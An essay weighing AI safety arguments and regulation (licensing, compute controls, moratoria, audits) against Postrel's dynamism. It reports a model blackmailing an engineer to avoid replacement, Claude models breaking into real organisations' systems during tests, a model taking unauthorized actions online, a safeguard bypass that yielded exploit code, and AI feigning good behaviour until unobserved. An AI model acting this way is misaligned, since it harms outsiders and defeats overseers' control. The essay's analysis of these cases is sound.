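AI safety advocates have a stronger reply than saying they favour technology, and it rests on dynamist premises. Trial and error works only while people can survive and correct their mistakes, so anyone who values it has reason to guard in advance against an error that would kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. Thierer accepts this principle by making an exception for catastrophic harm, so the disagreement is largely about whether AI poses such a danger and how much proof to demand.

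Nielsen uses the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, to show where ordinary correction works. Three Comets crashed within a year. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer planes. The market corrected the mistake because the danger was immediate and obvious to the customers who bore it.

It does worse when harm is slow, hard to see or spread over everybody. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). This solved the first problem but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand the damage. Governments then agreed to replace CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, supported the agreement and had been looking for substitutes for over a decade. Both sides can cite this case, because the market's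 correction created a worse danger that the market could not fix alone, but people discovered the danger through experience and had time to act.

Nielsen thinks AI could speed up the discovery of something worse, a "recipe for ruin", which is a cheap and simple way for an ordinary person or small group to do catastrophic damage to humanity. There might be no workable defense against some of these recipes. He doubts that keeping the AI obedient would help much, because a doomsday cult could use an obedient system to find such a recipe. He worries about how much power AI gives its users, whoever they are.

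Nielsen admits that his belief in such recipes rests partly on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a better feeling than economists for what lies undiscovered in nature. He also explains why detailed proof is hard to get. If people can already describe a route to extinction, it didn't take a superhuman intelligence to find it, and anyone who found a convincing route would hesitate to publish it. These difficulties are real, but they leave critics with little to test. Nielsen notes that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they could say which materials would split and why that would cause an explosion.

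Miller has a more specific reason to distrust trial and error. He compares AI developers to King Lear, who judged his daughters by their professions of love while he still held power and discovered their real intentions after he gave it away. A capable AI might learn what its testers want to see and behave well until it no longer needs their approval, so a long run of successful trials would be little evidence of how it would behave after that. Miller reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model, told that a fictional company was about to replace it, often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. The experiment supports his fear about what AI might do to preserve itself, but it also counts somewhat against the Lear comparison, because the testers did see the bad behavior.

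Miller admits that the record of past technology counts against his view. He told Pethokoukis that anyone who goes by trends "shouldn't be an AI doomer", but that he expects the trend to break because people are building something smarter than themselves. He said a better rifle still needs someone to fire it, whereas advanced AI is more like handing the whole army over to mercenaries. Whether the irreversible harm argument applies to AI depends on his prediction that the trend will break, and trial and error can't safely test that prediction.

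Speed matters too, even for mistakes that people could correct in principle. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who expected no cure-all for dangerous technology and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This resembles Postrel's view, but von Neumann also asked whether people could adjust fast enough. A society that needs decades to notice its mistakes, as with CFCs, would struggle with a technology that changes every few months.

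Toner accepts the argument from irreversible harm but also uses it against some of the remedies. She expects AI safety advocates to reply that dynamism is no use "if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered", and she agrees. She also thinks human agency is part of dynamism. Toner infers that Postrel, who doesn't write about this directly, would not celebrate a world in which rich corporations invent and compete while most people can't take part. By the same reasoning, an economy of machines that had replaced or subdued humans would not be dynamist, however inventive it was.

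Toner identifies three threats to a dynamist future: people could use AI to seize power and keep it, AI systems could take over, or humanity could gradually give up control over its own direction. If governments prevented an AI takeover by massively concentrating power, she writes, "we haven't succeeded". A single project with decisive power, or a worldwide surveillance system, could be as hard to undo as the disaster it was meant to prevent. The danger of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to prefer controls that people can later lift.

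Anyone who accepts the argument still has to compare probabilities. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (Miller, 2023) put humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 percent. Somebody who believes that may accept a great deal of concentrated power as the lesser danger, but somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent probably won't. Toner gives no figure and says she doesn't really have solutions, but she makes both sides count the same two losses.

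### The break-ins of 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 showed how correction works with current AI systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had entered the computer systems of three real organizations without permission. Testers measuring the models' hacking skills had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions.

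Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer report on September 9. It judged that the models had behaved badly, regardless of the testers' mistake, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the report contradicts the company's July explanation.

A dynamist would find much of this encouraging. The damage was limited, and the company found the failure, published it and revised its first explanation. It also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate for eight weeks with access to staff and a wider set of transcripts. People could learn from the failure without having foreseen exactly what would go wrong, and other laboratories could check their own tests for the same fault.

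The incidents also give AI safety advocates good grounds for concern. The organizations that Claude broke into had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and Nielsen expects markets to supply too little safety when the harm falls on outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, in which AI agents scanned 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Finding these break-ins depended on records that Anthropic controlled and on models that it could still switch off, and Miller fears a system for which neither would be true.

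Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that did not result from misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. All these break-ins happened during tests, which people who want more testing before release have to take into account.

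## Licensing, compute controls and moratoria compared with Postrel's definitions

### Licensing

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs official approval before training or releasing an AI model, so the company no longer decides when the model is ready. In 2023 the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* presented licensing as one of several options, but Toner recalls that people in AI policy who focus on existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation for months. That August she helped organize two workshops on how a license, or something like it, could work. She and her colleagues concluded that licensing wasn't feasible, at least at that time.

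Toner calls the push stasist, and it fits Postrel's definition. In a passage Toner quotes, Postrel complains that stasism "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions". A license to train is an extreme case, because the board would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Supporters can answer that only a handful of companies would ever have to apply, which limits the damage but doesn't make the rule any less technocratic.

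The idea returned in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the government was studying a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", like drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Trump was due to sign a milder order that month, with a voluntary review. The newsletter Nonzero reported that David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as the White House's AI czar, lobbied against it, and that the White House postponed the signing a few hours beforehand.

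Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

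Critics of regulation welcomed that clause but doubted it would hold. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout warned that the review could become de facto gatekeeping that favored established companies. David McGarry, writing in RealClearMarkets, predicted that companies with government contracts would treat every suggestion as a command. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) was friendlier to regulation and found the framework for a workable mandatory regime in the same section. None of the three used Postrel's terms.

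Ten days later, on June 12, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American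 interests.

While Fable was still unavailable, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026). The essay argued that the voluntary program had turned out to be a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". As evidence, it cited the loss of Fable and OpenAI's decision to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Dean Ball, who wrote the essay, said the views were his own, but he was about to join OpenAI, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

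The administration barred foreigners from using Fable, and Anthropic shut the model off to comply, so Ball is slightly wrong to say that the administration itself revoked public access. Because the administration used export controls, it restricted a model while literally keeping the order's promise not to create a license.

Later events mostly support Ball. Adam Conner, who is on the other side of politics, cites an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. In the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one. Ball's economic forecast is harder to assess because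 officials cleared both models within weeks. He expected such limits to break the AI industry within three to six months, since companies earn back the cost of training a model in its first few months on sale.

The best defense of such limits is that people who protect software need a head start. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong post from the end of June, largely agrees with Ball and calls the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". But it also argues that some restriction at the very frontier is necessary, because attackers who get a model on the same day as defenders can do a lot of damage before the defenders finish patching.

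This is a good reason to stagger a release, but it may not have applied to Fable. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, officials stopped a product over something people could already do with older ones, which is the kind of error Postrel expects from regulators who lack the relevant knowledge. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It still asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers.

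The improvised system does worse on Postrel's five rules than a published license would. Companies can't rely on requirements that nobody has written down, and outsiders can't criticize a framework they haven't seen. Officials who help choose the trusted partners also help decide which people may act on their own knowledge. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release the framework, partly so that Congress could use it in writing a law. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That would still be technocratic, but people could contest decisions and get them reversed.

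Nonzero warns that a government that reviews a powerful hacking model before anyone else also gets to use it first. Ordinary licensing doesn't carry this danger; the state board that tested Vidal Sassoon on finger waving gained no comparable power.

### Compute controls

Compute controls apply to the chips, data centers and processing power that AI needs, rather than to the finished model. The mildest kind requires a company to tell the government when it trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, but the company doesn't have to wait for permission.

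On Postrel's definitions, a reporting duty is barely stasist, because it leaves people free to experiment and is triggered by computing power, so officials don't have to judge what a model is for. It is also practical, because few companies can afford the enormous data centers needed to train the most advanced models. But SmarterX notes that better algorithms now reach the same ability with far less computing power, so a fixed threshold soon misses the systems it was meant to catch. Under a reporting duty, that mistake leaves some reports unfiled, whereas under a ban it would stop the wrong people.

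Limits on chips restrict who may buy them, or how many. Thierer objects to such limits, and his objection is reasonable when applied to a general cap, which would stop a hospital's experiment as readily as an AI company's. Export controls are harder to classify under Postrel's definitions. A government that denies chips to a rival may only want a military advantage, and may be willing to let its own companies change the world as fast as they like.

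A ban on building data centers goes furthest. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on their construction and export controls on chips. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, wrote in *Press Play To Continue* that advocates of such a move "are Luddites, of course". He doesn't use Postrel's categories, and the insult doesn't fit them neatly, since Postrel said the original Luddites weren't stasists. Some of the bill's sympathizers closely resemble her Luddites because they fear for their jobs. By Leicht's account, others worry about the environment, the power of large companies or catastrophic risk.

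The bill is more stasist than many of its supporters. It would stop construction regardless of what the building was for, and companies with existing data centers would keep them while newcomers could not build any. According to Leicht, Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill's premise within hours, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". They objected to its effect on American power and growth, whereas Postrel would object that a single national rule leaves no one free to try something else.

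Local votes are harder to classify under Postrel's definitions. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in nearly every local measure on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction in various ways. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents elsewhere complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

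Postrel counts elections as an emergent process, in which a result arises from many people's separate choices without anyone planning it. She also condemns activists who veto what other people want to build. A ballot measure against a data center can be both an emergent process and a veto. Her fifth rule, which allows strict local rules as long as people can go elsewhere, counts in favor of letting towns refuse. A company that loses in one county can try another, and towns that refuse can see whether those that accept come to regret it.

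The argument weakens as more towns refuse. If nearly every town votes no, the company has almost nowhere to go, and the combined effect is close to that of the Sanders bill, though no town chose that outcome.

Whether a measure is stasist also depends on its wording. It isn't stasist for neighbors to object when a data center raises their bills, because someone else has imposed that burden on them. A town can address such burdens by limiting noise or water use for every large building, which leaves builders free to find a way to comply, whereas a ban that names data centers leaves them no way to build one.

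### Moratoria

A pause for safety research and a permanent ban may impose the same restrictions at first, but they differ in what would persuade a supporter to lift them. Someone who would resume development after a fixed period, or after researchers had solved a stated problem, is a technocrat in Postrel's terms, because they want progress in a certain order. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" takes this position in asking for a six-month pause. Someone whom no result could satisfy is closer to Postrel's reactionary, at least about AI. Conti fits this description, since he would reject AI even if it were guaranteed to be safe.

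A pause that lasts until somebody proves advanced AI is safe will be permanent if nobody can prove it, whatever its supporters intended. Hassett's drug-style approval could have had the same effect, since a license that requires proof of safety works as a moratorium until someone provides that proof.

Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known argument that a pause would concentrate power. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a September 2023 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, she argued that a pause in only some countries would give the lead to less careful ones, and that a worldwide pause would need a global enforcement authority, which could become a permanent tyranny. She also thought a pause would slow the safety research it was meant to help, because researchers learn by experimenting on the newest models. Belrose didn't use Postrel's terms, but her objections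 to central control and to the loss of feedback are dynamist.

Her point about research is strongest against a long pause, because during a short one researchers could still learn plenty from existing models, including why Claude discounted evidence that it was on the real internet. Her point about tyranny depends on how much inspectors would have to watch. If advanced AI needs vast data centers, a treaty could work through inspections of a few hundred buildings, which is intrusive but not a world government. Leicht accepts that it needs them, writing that nobody can build human-level AI "in a cave with a box of scraps". But the improvements in algorithms that undermine reporting thresholds would undermine inspections too. Inspectors would have to watch more and smaller computers each year, and an indefinite pause would drift toward the surveillance that Toner dislikes in Bostrom's paper.

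Supporters of a pause can also reply that power is concentrating anyway, in a few companies and perhaps eventually in AI systems. Leicht is less worried about the companies. He thinks it fortunate that liberal democracies control most of the supply chain and that several private firms lead the field, because the firms check one another by competing for staff and customers. He therefore doesn't want to "reshuffle the deck".

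Leicht's main argument is political and addressed to people who care only about catastrophe. An effective pause would need an enforceable treaty, since a single country that stayed out could attract the chips, money and talent. But the coalition that could pass a pause in Congress is made up of the populist left and right, most of whom care more about jobs or the power of technology companies than about extinction. With an election approaching, they would settle for a domestic ban and leave the treaty for later. AI development would then restart abroad, with less democratic oversight.

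This is a serious problem for any plan that begins with an American ban. Some pause advocates insist on a treaty first, but that only partly answers it, because Leicht doubts that the United States now has the influence to get one. However, he is predicting how legislators will behave, and he allows that a near miss could change the politics. His argument, like Thierer's objection that rival powers won't hold back, doesn't show that pause advocates are stasists.

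### Policies that fit the dynamist rules

Toner names several policies she thinks fit Postrel's rules. Transparency requirements and whistleblower protections give people better information to act on, make it easier to hold companies to their commitments, and help critics. Outside audits help create and enforce credible commitments, and Toner thinks they could count as one of the nested frameworks in Postrel's fifth rule. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, let people all over the world use, test and study AI without asking its maker. She also favors building technologies that defend against other technologies, though she admits she can't easily match this to any of the five rules.

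Toner makes an exception for open models and wants "some precautionary friction" before anyone releases the most advanced ones. A dynamist can accept this because a mistaken release would be hard to correct. *The Once and Future Fable 5* notes that users can cheaply strip the safety restrictions out of an open model. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours and bring it back with a better filter, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

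Leicht's alternative to a pause is close to Toner's list. He would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent assessment, and choose narrower interventions only after seeing what the assessors find. He hopes officials will do this with "technocratic" rigor, and he means the word as praise. But his plan is more dynamist than that word suggests, because it has no fixed end state and each step depends on what people learned from the last.

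The first large trial of outside audits is due to begin within weeks. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it was voluntary, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord had no dates until December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes what the companies agreed that day with the administration's AI task force:

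| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The plan has some dynamist features. Each company writes its own standards, so the six firms can try different approaches, and no official has to approve a model. But the commitments are weak. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

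Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that left out the largest risks. Avani Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these definitions. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Unpublished audits would inform directors but do little for the outside criticism that Postrel's fourth rule protects.

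Ball has proposed a firmer version, in which the law would require AI companies to publish safety plans and government-certified private auditors would check each company against its own plan. This would make the promises enforceable while leaving their content to the companies. It would also give officials a say over who can judge safety, and there may not be many candidates. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, estimates that the United States has at most 500 top-tier AI researchers, and asks which of them would rather audit a laboratory than work in one. If the government certified only two or three auditing firms, and AI companies needed a favorable report to operate, those firms would in effect be a licensing board.
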